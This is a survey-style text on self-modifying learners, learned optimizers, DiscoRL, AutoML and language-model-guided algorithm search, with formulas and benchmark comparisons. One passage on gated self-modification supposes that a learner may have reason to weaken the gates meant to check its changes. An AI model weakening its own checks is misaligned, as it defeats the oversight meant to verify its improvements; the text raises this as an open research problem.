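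Wang and colleagues use a strong standard called distribution-free learnability. For any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples must be enough to get that close to the best rule in the family with that confidence. The same number must work for any source of data, as long as the examples are drawn independently from that source. They prove that a self-modifying learner meets this standard if and only if the family of all the rules it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. If the learner can't go beyond polynomials of degree 10, that family has a VC dimension of 11. If there is no cap on the degree, the family's VC dimension is infinite, even though each version of the learner has a finite one.

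The mathematics is the standard theory of learning from samples, applied to everything the learner could become. "Not learnable" means only that no number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough in every case. A learner without a cap can still learn any particular polynomial rule if it raises the degree cautiously as more data arrive, but it can't determine beforehand how much data it will need.

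To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates:

- **Validation:** the new version's error on a separate set of n examples must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** the new version's rules must all belong to a reference family, fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.

Here ε allows for chance differences between the validation set and the rest of the world. Apart from a constant factor, it is

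ε = √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where δ is the acceptable probability that the allowance turns out to be too small. It counts twice because the old version's error may look worse than it is and the new version's may look better. What remains is a true improvement of at least τ, the margin.

For example, if K is 10, δ is 5% and there are 32,500 validation examples, then ε is about 0.02. With a margin of 0.01, the measured error has to fall by 5 percentage points to guarantee a real improvement of 1 point. If the first version has an error of 30% and the best rule in the reference family has an error of 10%, at most 20 changes can pass the gates, since each one lowers the true error by at least 1 point.

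The learner can use the same validation set for any number of changes, because ε covers every rule in the reference family at once, but nobody may adjust the family, the cap or the margin after looking at the validation results. The learner must also be unable to weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues point out that the learner may have a reason to weaken them, and that a gate protecting the gates would need protection of its own. They don't claim to have solved this.

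The designer chooses K and τ, but no designer can remove the trade-off between flexibility and data. A human analyst with the same 20 points and a free choice of polynomials could be fooled in the same way. If the analyst knows that the true rule changes sign at most twice, quadratics are enough and far fewer points are needed. That knowledge is an inductive bias from outside the sample, and a program can also get one from its designer or from earlier tasks.

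### Large neural networks

The formula for ε gives useless values for large neural networks. If K is a billion and there are a million validation examples, ε is about 32, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The validation gate would therefore reject every change. Yet large networks often predict new cases well. Wang and colleagues accept this, and give as reasons that training favors some solutions over others, that the networks' inductive biases suit their tasks, and that real data have helpful structure. They reply that a fixed large network may do well, but a learner that keeps approving more flexible versions can end up with no worst-case guarantee. That is true, but a network with an ε of 32 had no useful guarantee of this kind before it changed anything. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect self-modification in particular to make such a network fail.

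Flexibility also matters much less when the program tests a change on fresh data. Suppose it chooses a candidate by any method, then measures the candidate's error on 10,000 examples that played no part in the choice. By a standard inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error, whether the candidate has ten adjustable numbers or a trillion. But the examples are no longer fresh once the results have influenced the next candidate, so a long series of changes needs a lot of data.

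*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with statistical evidence of improvement, and keeps the process that proposes changes separate from the one that confirms them. Its method also limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. For instance, a total allowance of 5% could be split into 2.5% for the first decision, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The paper's experiments, on numerical and synthetic problems, measure a trade-off between wrong changes, missed improvements and the resources used for checking.

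Even fresh examples are evidence only about similar cases. If a rewritten program operates in situations that the examples didn't cover, its test results may be a poor guide to its performance there, however many examples were used. A designer can reduce this problem by collecting more varied examples, but a human judge with only the same examples and no other knowledge could not assess the change any better than the program could.

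## Have machines found learning algorithms better than those people wrote?

A program can test learning rules on data just as it tests any other change to itself. Some rules found by meta-learning beat the best hand-written ones, for instance at learning to play Atari games. Hand-written rules still work better elsewhere, including in training larger language models.

### The mathematics of an outer loop

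Let θ stand for the numbers that the inner loop learns, such as the weights of a neural network, and φ for the numbers that determine how it learns. At each step the inner loop computes

new θ = f_φ(θ, g, s)

where g is the gradient of the error and s is a memory, such as a running average of past gradients. In plain gradient descent, φ is a single number, the step size, and the new θ is θ − φ × g.

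The outer loop looks for the φ that gives the lowest average error over T inner steps and over many tasks:

J(φ) = average over tasks of [L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + … + L(θ_T)] / T

It then moves φ a little way downhill:

new φ = φ − β × (gradient of J)

One way to get this gradient is to work backwards through all T inner steps with calculus, but over long runs the result can be very noisy. Another way, called evolution strategies, adds small random amounts ε₁, …, εₙ to φ, runs the inner loop with each altered rule, and estimates

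gradient of J ≈ [J(φ + ε₁)ε₁ + … + J(φ + εₙ)εₙ] / (nσ²)

where σ is the typical size of the alterations. People choose most of what appears in these formulas:

| Symbol | Meaning | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| θ | what the system has learned about a task | the inner loop |
| φ | the adjustable part of the learning rule | the outer loop |
| f | the form of the rule and the inputs it receives | people |
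| L | the measure of error | people |
| the tasks | what the rule practices on | people |
| T, n, σ, β | length of practice, number and size of trials, outer step size | people |

A small example has two tasks with one unknown, w, which starts at 0. The error is (w − 3)²/2 on the first task and 2(w − 1)² on the second. The inner loop takes one step of gradient descent with step size φ, which brings w to 3φ on the first task and 4φ on the second. When φ is 0.1, the average error J is 2.18. The outer loop computes J at φ = 0.11 and φ = 0.09 and gets 2.10 and 2.27, so J falls by about 8.85 per unit increase in φ. With an outer step size β of 0.01, the first update raises φ to about 0.19. Further updates bring it to 0.34, a compromise between the best values for the two tasks, which are 1 and 0.25.

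If the author had supplied only the first task, the outer loop would have settled on φ = 1, which solves that task in one step. On the second task, the same rule moves w from 0 to 4 and then to −8, and the error grows from 2 to 18 and then to 162. A learned rule can work perfectly on the tasks it was trained on but increase the error on others, and researchers have struggled with this problem since they began training such rules.

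### Learned optimizers

A learned optimizer is a rule of this kind for training neural networks. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a widely used design in which f is a tiny neural network with 197 adjustable numbers. For each weight of the network being trained, f receives 39 inputs, including the gradient and several running averages, and outputs the direction and size of the next change. The same f handles every weight, so it can train networks of any size.

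In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, as a learner. It could learn from examples by changing its memory while its weights stayed fixed. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used a recurrent network as an optimizer in 2016. A year later Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced MAML, which learns only the starting values of θ and then updates them by gradient descent. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) note that MAML therefore inherits the wide applicability of gradient descent, a rule that people wrote. Optimizers with a learned f had no such guarantee, and many became unstable on unfamiliar tasks, on longer runs or on models with a billion or more weights.

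In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google tried to solve this with scale. They used about 4,000 TPU-months (one TPU-month is one of Google's AI chips running for a month) to meta-train a learned optimizer, also called VeLO. Its tasks included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. On a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam, the standard hand-written optimizer, with Adam's step size tuned for each task. It was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. The researchers reported that VeLO itself needed no tuning.

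An independent test was much less favorable. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-written optimizers, all at their default settings, on four larger tasks from another benchmark. VeLO reached the lowest training error on one task, predicting properties of molecules, but on image classification its training error was more than twice Adam's. The number of training steps also had to be set in advance, and a wrong number could make VeLO miss its target. Planning for 75% of the time budget worked on one task and failed on another, while planning for 100% did the reverse. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the original 83 tasks may have been too similar to the ones VeLO was trained on.

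Moudgil and colleagues found that VeLO also failed on models with more than 600 million weights. They then trained their own optimizer, Celo2, with far less computing: 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Celo2 could still train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks used in its own training, and it did better there than both VeLO and AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

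Most of this improvement came from people changing the structure of the search, and Celo2 transferred further than VeLO partly because its designers left less for it to learn. They had the learned network supply only the direction of each step, and let the user tune the step size instead of leaving it to the outer loop. They rescaled the network's output to a standard size at every step. They borrowed a technique from Muon, a hand-written optimizer that stops a few strong directions from dominating the changes to a layer. During practice, they multiplied the starting weights by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000 so that the rule could not depend on one scale.

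On a language model with 124 million weights, the best version of Celo2 essentially tied with Muon, finishing with an error of 3.3559 against Muon's 3.3564. The two versions differed only in whether the learned network or a plain running average of gradients supplied the direction of each update, so on this task the learned part did about as well as one line of hand-written code.

In July 2026 Huang, Thérien and colleagues reported somewhat better results in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. Their outer loop at first rewards a rule for copying the changes that a hand-written optimizer would make. The weight on copying then falls gradually to zero, leaving only the error on the task, so the rule can depart from the hand-written optimizer. Training runs also start from scratch less often and instead restart from half-trained networks, where learned optimizers tend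 to go wrong. The resulting optimizer beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. It also trained an image classifier to 76.4% accuracy, against 74.0% with AdamW. At 1.3 billion weights Muon was still best, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers adapt less well to changes in model size than strong hand-written ones do. They trained the optimizers on only four tiny tasks and expect larger-scale training to help, though the history of VeLO shows that scale alone may not be enough.

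Saving compute may turn out to be a better argument for learned optimizers than final accuracy. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes one that took 0.87 GPU-hours to meta-train on tasks of 160 steps. It then trained a model with 85 million weights, about 10,000 times the size of the largest model used in meta-training. On one image task, finding good settings for AdamW took 17 runs and 7.5 GPU-hours, more than eight times the GPU-hours used for the entire meta-training.

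### DiscoRL

An outer loop has more to discover about learning from reward than about learning from gradients. A reinforcement-learning agent acts, receives rewards and has to work out which of its actions led to them. In most hand-written algorithms, the agent predicts how much reward will follow from a position or an action and compares successive predictions, much as Samuel's checkers program compared successive scores. Researchers took decades to work out what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

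*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) used an outer loop to learn an update rule, called LPG, that determines both what an agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. LPG was learned on simple tasks such as grid worlds and still worked on Atari games, but it did not displace hand-written algorithms. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) noted that attempts to meta-learn general reinforcement learning algorithms had often failed to outperform those written by people.

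That changed with DiscoRL, a system from Google DeepMind that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl* and in an article in *Nature*. Its learning rule is a neural network called the meta-network, which starts with random weights and so at first teaches agents nothing useful. Discovery works as follows:

1. A large population of agents plays different games. Each agent puts out probabilities for its next action and an additional list of numbers, its predictions, to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
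2. The meta-network receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and computes targets: what the probabilities and predictions should have been.
3. Each agent changes its own weights to move closer to its targets, then keeps playing.
4. The outer loop measures how much reward the changed agents earn and works backwards through their changes to find how each weight of the meta-network affected it. It adjusts the meta-network accordingly.

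The predictions have no built-in purpose, so they become useful only if the meta-network learns what to predict and how to use it. When discovery ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

They ran the process on the 57 Atari games of a standard benchmark and called the resulting rule Disco57. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier hand-written rule. The score is an interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. On the scale normally used for Atari, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

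DiscoRL is a stronger counterexample to the knowledge claim than Samuel's checkers program. Samuel was no master of checkers, but the people who built DiscoRL specialize in designing learning algorithms, the skill at which it surpassed them. Its Atari score isn't evidence that the rule transfers to other games, however, because the outer loop had shaped the rule on the same 57 games, even though the agents in the final test were new.

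Oh and colleagues applied the Disco57 rule unchanged to two other collections, ProcGen (randomly generated game levels) and DMLab-30 (three-dimensional worlds). They also tested it on three single games: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a long and varied dungeon game; and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Across its benchmarks, the rule beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them. It also worked for agents with far more weights and training data than those used to discover it.

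The results improved as discovery used more experience and more games, including harder and more varied ones. Adding ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the Atari games brought the collection to 103 environments and produced Disco103, a stronger rule than Disco57. The designers understood no more about learning rules than before, so their understanding of reinforcement learning was not what had held Disco57 back. But people had also built all 103 environments, so the designers' contribution had partly moved from writing rules to supplying environments for practice.

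Researchers only partly understand what the discovered rule computes. Although no one programmed DiscoRL to do so, its predictions pick up important events a moderate time ahead, such as an unusually large reward, and how undecided the agent will be about its next actions. The standard prediction, called a value, adds up expected future reward and does not show either of these separately.

People still decided what form a learning rule could take. Every rule the meta-network can express sets targets for an agent's actions and predictions, and the agent then moves toward those targets by gradient descent, so the search cannot find a rule that uses no targets. People also had to discover a search space that was wide enough to contain something new and smooth enough for an outer loop to search in small steps. A search whose small steps each improve the score is poorly suited to finding ideas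 that would lower the score before raising it. The outer loop also takes the reward as given, although deciding what to reward is one of the hardest problems in applying reinforcement learning.

### Disco103 in other hands

Independent tests of the published rule give a more mixed picture. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used Disco103 to train small agents for 4 million steps on six tasks, and compared it with DQN, a hand-written algorithm from 2015:

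| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Higher figures are better, and each is an average over five agents. Disco103 won on two of the six tasks, one of them narrowly, even though all four Atari games here were among those used to discover it. The agents were much smaller than DiscoRL's own, received the contents of the game's memory instead of images, and trained for a fraction of the time. The comparison therefore shows that the rule's advantage depends on conditions like those in which it was discovered, and doesn't contradict the published scores.

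Adding teammates who are also learning is another way to change the conditions. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested the learned rule Disco103 on two such tasks, and trying nine combinations of two settings barely changed its results. The same tuning clearly improved a hand-written multi-agent algorithm on one of the tasks. Tuning for a new situation may therefore help a learned rule less.

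Gaspard also tested whether people need to design the practice games. He replaced them with sixteen games whose dynamics and rewards came from neural networks with random weights, and ran DiscoRL's procedure from a random start. Agents trained with the discovered rule did better than agents trained with its untrained version on all 26 games he tried: the sixteen practice games, four others from the same generator and the six tasks in the table. The discovered rule beat DQN on only one of the 26, a generated game. This was a single run with less than a hundredth of the experience used for Disco57, so it doesn't show how far the approach could go. Gaspard still designed the generator, and he kept only games on which an algorithm related to DQN had already learned something.

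### Learning algorithms that nobody wrote

Researchers built DiscoRL to find a learning rule, and they knew where in the system it would be. Language models, by contrast, acquired one as a by-product of training to predict text. If a prompt contains several invented words with their plurals, a model can often form the plural of the next one, although none of its weights change. The model's designers wrote the procedure that trains the weights, but not the one by which the trained model learns from examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. Researchers attribute this ability to properties of the training text.

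The prompt experiment alone doesn't distinguish learning something new from recognizing something familiar, because a similar pattern may have appeared in the model's training data. Kirsch and colleagues separated the two in a controlled setting. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to read a series of labelled images and predict the label of the next image. All the images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but each task mixed the pixels with a different random matrix and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might be labelled 7. The usual appearance of digits is little help in a new task, so the network has to find the pattern in that task's examples.

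The number of different scramblings in training turned out to be decisive:

- With few tasks, the network memorized them all. It gave the right label from the start, did not improve as it read more examples, and failed on new tasks.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it was facing. Its accuracy rose as it read, but only on tasks from its training.
- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, its accuracy also rose on scramblings it had never encountered, and even on images of other things.

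In the last case, the network had acquired a learning algorithm. The outer loop used the same code in all three cases, so adding tasks was enough to produce a different kind of program.

Kirsch and colleagues compared this network with methods that include more human design. Each method used 99 examples to predict the label of the hundredth, and all meta-learning was done only on MNIST. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

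| Method | MNIST digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70% | 51% | 38% | 15% | 10% |
| MAML | 54% | 48% | 36% | 17% | 11% |
| VSML | 79% | 68% | 55% | 24% | 17% |
| Transformer | 74% | 62% | 53% | 19% | 15% |

VSML, an earlier system by Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber, is also a learned learning algorithm. Many parts of its network share the same weights, so the order of the inputs and labels cannot matter, which makes it hard for the network to memorize tasks. The transformer had no such restriction and came fairly close to VSML's performance. Each figure is based on at most a few hundred predictions, so small differences may be chance, but both learned algorithms did far better than gradient descent on clothing and Japanese characters.

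That lead applies to a narrow kind of learning. In the comparison, gradient descent saw each example only once and had to update after each one. It normally goes over the data many times, and with tens of thousands of examples it classifies handwritten digits almost perfectly. The transformer can't use that much data, because the computation needed to read a sequence grows with the square of its length, and it can handle only inputs of the size it trained on. On photographs it barely beat guessing. Its accuracy rose to about 45% when it was given features from a network already trained on photographs, so much of what it lacked was knowledge about images rather than a better way to learn.

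People's choices also affected the result in less obvious ways. An older kind of recurrent network reached only 25% on MNIST in the same test. Across several designs, the amount of memory a network had for what it had read so far was a better predictor of its ability to learn than its number of weights. Training could also plateau for about 35,000 steps before the ability to learn appeared. Using one fixed labelling for part of every batch removed the plateau, apparently because the network first memorized that easy case and then generalized from it. A designer who had stopped after 30,000 steps, or picked the older kind of network, might have concluded that the method didn't work.

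### How much can an outer loop design?

Some sceptics think that an outer loop can never design most of a learning algorithm, because it gets too little information. To evaluate one candidate rule, it has to let the rule learn something, which may take hours or days. If the outcome is just "better" or "worse", each trial provides at most one bit, so a thousand trials provide at most a thousand bits, about as much as 125 characters of text. On this view, an outer loop is a good way to choose settings within a family of algorithms that people designed, but it can't produce an algorithm so complicated that its own programmers have no idea how it learns.

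The sceptics' main example is a 2021 search for new reinforcement-learning algorithms by John Co-Reyes and colleagues. The search produced a short formula for the agent's error, containing at most about 104 bits of information. People wrote everything else, probably thousands of lines of code. One run of the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a well-known method of learning from successive predictions, but the researchers had deliberately given the search a language that could express the methods they already knew.

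Learned optimizers fit this description well. The 197 numbers in the standard design take up about 6,300 bits at ordinary precision, and people supply the running averages, the rescaling and usually the schedule of step sizes. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* fits it even better. It searched a family of algorithms that mathematical theory had already shown to be sound, and found a rule in the form of a neural network. The researchers then worked out what the network was doing and replaced it with a formula.

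DiscoRL is harder to reconcile with the argument. According to Gaspard, each agent's lifetime lasted 20 million to 200 million steps, and Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps, or at most about 1,700 lifetimes. At one bit per lifetime, the outer loop would have gained roughly 200 characters' worth of information, which is hardly enough to turn a random neural network into one of the best learning rules in its field. The premise of one bit per trial, which is true of a search that only compares final scores, is false here. The outer loop adjusted the meta-network while the agents were still learning, and each adjustment used a gradient that gave a direction for every weight.

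In-context learning fits the premise even less well. The outer loop is ordinary training, and a trial is one pass through a sequence of a hundred images or a passage of text. Each trial takes a fraction of a second, so training can include an enormous number of them, and each yields a gradient for every weight in the network. The resulting algorithm learns from examples by a method its programmers did not write and cannot simply read off from the network's weights. According to the argument, an outer loop could not produce this kind of algorithm.

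These cases suggest a narrower version of the argument, that an outer loop gets less information per unit of compute when each inner run takes longer and when it can observe less before the run ends. The transformer's inner loop lasts for 99 examples, and people designed little of how it learns. The inner loop of a language-model optimizer lasts for tens of thousands of steps, each requiring a lot of compute, and people still supply most of the structure or have the rule start by copying theirs. Training the rule on small tasks reduces the compute needed to get this information, but the rule may not transfer to larger tasks.

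Even where the argument holds, it limits how much of an algorithm the machine designs, not how well the algorithm performs. A hundred bits can pick out one formula from about 10³⁰, and if that formula works better than any that people knew, the algorithm improves even though people wrote the other thousands of lines.

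## Does automated machine learning stay inside the space its authors chose?

Automated machine learning (AutoML) never leaves its search space, because a search can only return candidates it can express. How much this restricts the result depends on the space. Some spaces contain a few thousand close variants of a network people had already designed, and others contain every program a computer can run.

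*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) splits such a system into a search space, a search method that decides which candidates to try, and an evaluator. For the line-fitter with three update rules to choose from, the search method was to try them all.

### A space of 15,625 networks

Neural architecture search looks for a good arrangement of a network's layers. Searching over whole networks is usually too expensive, so researchers search for a small building block, called a cell, and repeat it inside a fixed skeleton. Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a space of this kind for networks that classify images, and made it small enough to examine completely. Each cell has four nodes, with a connection from every node to every later one, which makes six connections. Each connection does one of five things:

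- drop the signal
- pass it on unchanged
- apply a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each point of the image
- apply a 3 × 3 convolution, which also mixes in the neighboring points
- average each 3 × 3 neighborhood

That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and picking one takes just under 14 bits. Dong and Yang trained all of them on three image datasets, so anyone can now search this space by looking up the results.

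They also fixed everything outside the cell. The skeleton contains 15 copies of it, and every network trains for 200 passes through the data with the same recipe. They chose four nodes because a cell needs that many to resemble a residual block, a successful design that people published in 2015, so the space contained a known good answer before any search began. It did not contain attention, the operation at the core of today's language models, so no search method could have found it there. Adding a sixth operation would raise the count to 46,656, and adding a fifth node instead would raise it to almost ten million, but every candidate would still be a small image network with the same skeleton. *Towards Less Constrained Macro-Neural Architecture Search* (2022) describes a similar benchmark in which the skeleton can also vary, but only among 3,256 versions.

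### Random search catches up

By 2019 researchers had developed elaborate ways to search such spaces. ENAS uses reinforcement learning to train a second network that proposes architectures. DARTS blends all the operations and adjusts the blend by gradient descent. Both looked much better than random search in published comparisons, where random search had tried only one architecture against ENAS and 8 or 24 against DARTS.

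Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS used. In one version, they trained hundreds of random architectures briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated. In the other, all architectures shared one set of weights, so it took little computing to score thousands of random ones before retraining the best from scratch.

| Method | Perplexity on news text | Error on small photographs |
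|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Lower is better in both columns. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The ENAS error is for its best run, and the other errors are averages. Random search with shared weights had the best score on text, but a second run with different random numbers reached only 56.5, so its lead over DARTS may have been luck. A hand-designed network scored 54.4, better than all four, but it used an addition that might have improved the others too.

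Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with random selection. For each method, they drew eight random architectures from its search space and trained them the same way as the ones the method had found. Across five image datasets, the architectures found by search did worse on average than the random ones in 13 of 40 comparisons.

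Researchers trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy and the best 97.56%. Using a deliberately worse set of operations lowered accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while the choice of training recipe changed it by more than three points. The high scores were therefore due mostly to the people who had designed the cell structure and the training recipes.

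Search could still have improved accuracy somewhat. The best architecture made about 18% fewer errors than the average one, which was 97.03% accurate. But retraining the same architecture with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points on average, and often changed its rank, so some of that gap is noise. The result is also specific to spaces like this one, from which people had already removed nearly all the bad candidates.

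### Starting from high-school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove as much of this human design as they could. Each candidate is a whole learning algorithm, written as a program with three parts: Setup prepares the memory, Predict guesses the answer for an example, and Learn changes the memory after the correct answer appears. The programs use up to 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The list contains no derivatives and nothing from machine learning.

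The search starts with a population of empty programs. At each step it removes the oldest program, picks ten at random, copies the best of those, and changes the copy by adding, deleting or altering instructions. The test tasks are tiny, so one processor core can evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

Good programs are rare in this space. Even when Real and colleagues allowed only the operations needed to fit a straight-line relationship, and fixed the length of each part to match a known solution, only about one random program in ten million beat ordinary gradient descent. Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search here. On nonlinear problems, random search found nothing, while evolution still succeeded. The search method matters far more when people haven't already filled the space with good solutions.

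The best-known result is that evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the method that calculates how each weight in a neural network contributed to the error. The search had substantial hints. Real and colleagues used a two-layer network with random weights to label the data, so they knew such a network could solve the task. They again fixed the length of each part of the program and allowed only operations that such networks use. When the search had a single task, it copied the labelling network's weights into the program. When it had 100 tasks, each with different weights, it found code that could learn the weights. Varied tasks also led from memorizing to learning in the experiments with scrambled digits.

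They then dropped these hints and ran the search on pairs of image classes, with 58 operations available for both predicting and learning. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of classes. After the researchers tuned the constants in all the programs, the best program reached 84.06% accuracy on the full-sized images, against 82.22% for the two-layer network. It used several known techniques, including averaging the weights over the course of training.

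A less familiar discovery came from tasks with ten classes instead of two, where 24 of 30 runs produced programs that calculate their step size from the average of their own weights. None of the 30 comparison runs did so. Real and colleagues don't know why it helps. The discovery is a small piece of evidence against the foresight claim.

The structure of the programs still limited what the search could find. The programs handle one example at a time, so they can't express batch normalization, a common technique that compares examples within a group. They also have no loops, so evolution has to find each layer of a deep network separately. Another designer could remove either restriction, but that would make the space even larger and harder to search.

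### Lion

In 2023 Xiangning Chen and others at Google used a similar search to find an optimizer. They gave up the empty start and began with AdamW, the standard hand-written rule. Evolution then altered the program, and the researchers tested the most promising results on larger and larger tasks. They deleted the statements that turned out to make no difference, and were left with a rule they called Lion:

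c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

new θ = θ − α × [sign(c) + λθ]

new m = β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here θ is a weight, g its gradient, m a running average of past gradients, α the step size, and λ a small number that pulls weights toward zero. The usual values of β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.99. The rule uses only the sign of c, so weights with c = 0.001 and c = 50 move equally far. Lion takes less memory than AdamW, which needs a second running average to set how far each weight moves.

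In the original tests, Lion needed as little as a fifth of the usual computing to pre-train some image models. The company MosaicML soon used it to train the language model MPT-7B. More careful comparisons have been less favorable. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned Lion and its rivals equally thoroughly on language models of up to 1.2 billion weights, and Lion did about as well as AdamW, the standard rule. The fastest rules in that comparison, including Muon, were designed by people, not found by program search.

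### Language models that propose the code

The evolutionary searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion change programs at random, and nearly all of the changes are useless. A language model that has read a great deal of code can propose changes that are much more likely to work. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, gives a language model some of the best programs found so far, prompts it for a better one, runs the result, and keeps it if it scores well. It found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, while the largest set known before had 496. People had written most of the program, and the search changed only the function that determines which point to add next.

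Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), can rewrite entire programs, and Google has used some of its results in its own AI work. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese article on how AI "teaches itself", reports that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by about 1%. Gemini is the language model that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes.

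These two figures also show that speeding up this routine could not have saved much training time. Running 23% faster cuts the routine's own running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of total training time, the routine took up about 5% of the total, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The change also did not alter Gemini's learning algorithm, so the model learned the same things slightly sooner.

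Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that improvements of this kind stop when the code reaches the limits of the hardware. They argue that a better learning algorithm would benefit every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, searched for such algorithms with a system called POISE. It starts from GRPO, a widely used way to train language models by reinforcement. The model being trained writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and each answer gets a reward r. GRPO then makes the answer more or less likely in proportion to

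A = (r − average r) / spread of r

Gemini 3 Pro proposes changes to this algorithm, writes the code, and studies the results before proposing more. POISE tested 64 algorithms, including GRPO. The best raised a weighted average of six mathematics scores from 47.8 to 52.5.

One of its improvements changes which answers count toward the average. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores 0, and an answer in the wrong format scores −1. If four of the eight answers are wrong but properly formatted and the other four are badly formatted, the average is −0.5 and the spread is 0.5. The properly formatted wrong answers then get A = +1, so the model learns to give more of them. The improved algorithm averages only the scores of properly formatted answers, which lowers A for these wrong answers to 0.

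Another ingredient, "analytic-variance scaling", looks less like a discovery. Its formula for the spread is algebraically the same as GRPO's, except in how it avoids dividing by zero. A stricter format penalty and a lower randomness setting were introduced with it and are more likely causes of any gain.

The overall gain also depends heavily on one competition with 30 problems, which accounts for more than two thirds of it. In that competition, the number of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 to 13. The search used the same overall score to choose among its algorithms, so that score probably overstates how well the winner performs. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't determined which change caused which gain, or shown that the algorithms work outside mathematics.

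The best algorithm descended from a variant that scored 44.2, well below GRPO. A search that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded that variant. POISE also estimates which algorithms are likely to have good descendants, so it kept the variant.

People chose the model that POISE trained, the 5,000 practice problems, the step size and the tests. A-Evolve-Training, a system Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, could change more. Over several weeks and without human help, it changed the data and the training recipe for a model with 30 billion weights. It came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard with a score of 0.86, while the best human entry scored 0.87. People had still set the objective and the space it searched.

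### What a general language leaves in place

Python can express any learning algorithm, so a search over Python code is limited by how many candidates it can test. AutoML-Zero could test thousands a second because its tasks were tiny, but POISE had to train a language model on eight large processors to test each candidate.

With so few trials, the outcome depends heavily on which ideas the proposer tends to suggest. Just as universal search spends most of its time on short programs, a search guided by a language model spends most of its trials on ideas the model is likely to produce. If each proposal were an independent draw, and the model suggested some unusual idea once in a thousand times, a search with 63 proposals would have a 94% chance of never trying it. POISE's proposals do respond to earlier results, which can make an unusual idea more likely, but only if those results point toward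 it.

The designers of a search can address these habits. Chen and colleagues describe one system that mixes several language models so that the search doesn't inherit the inductive bias of just one. In another system, a better way of storing and selecting candidates made up for using a smaller model.

More elaborate searches aren't always better, though. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. A simple agent that keeps a change only if it raises the score did nearly as well as the best agent that explores a branching tree of possibilities. The simple approach tended to work best where improvements were common, while broader exploration tended to work best where they were rare. Similarly, random search did well in the cell spaces, where improvements were common, but failed in the space of AutoML-Zero, where they were rare.

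### What agents change when they may change anything

Chi and colleagues tested whether agents with this freedom use it. They gave each agent ten research projects, one at a time, each with a working training algorithm. The agent had four hours on one processor to improve the algorithm, and could rewrite anything except the final test. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and compared the result with the original algorithm's result under the same conditions.

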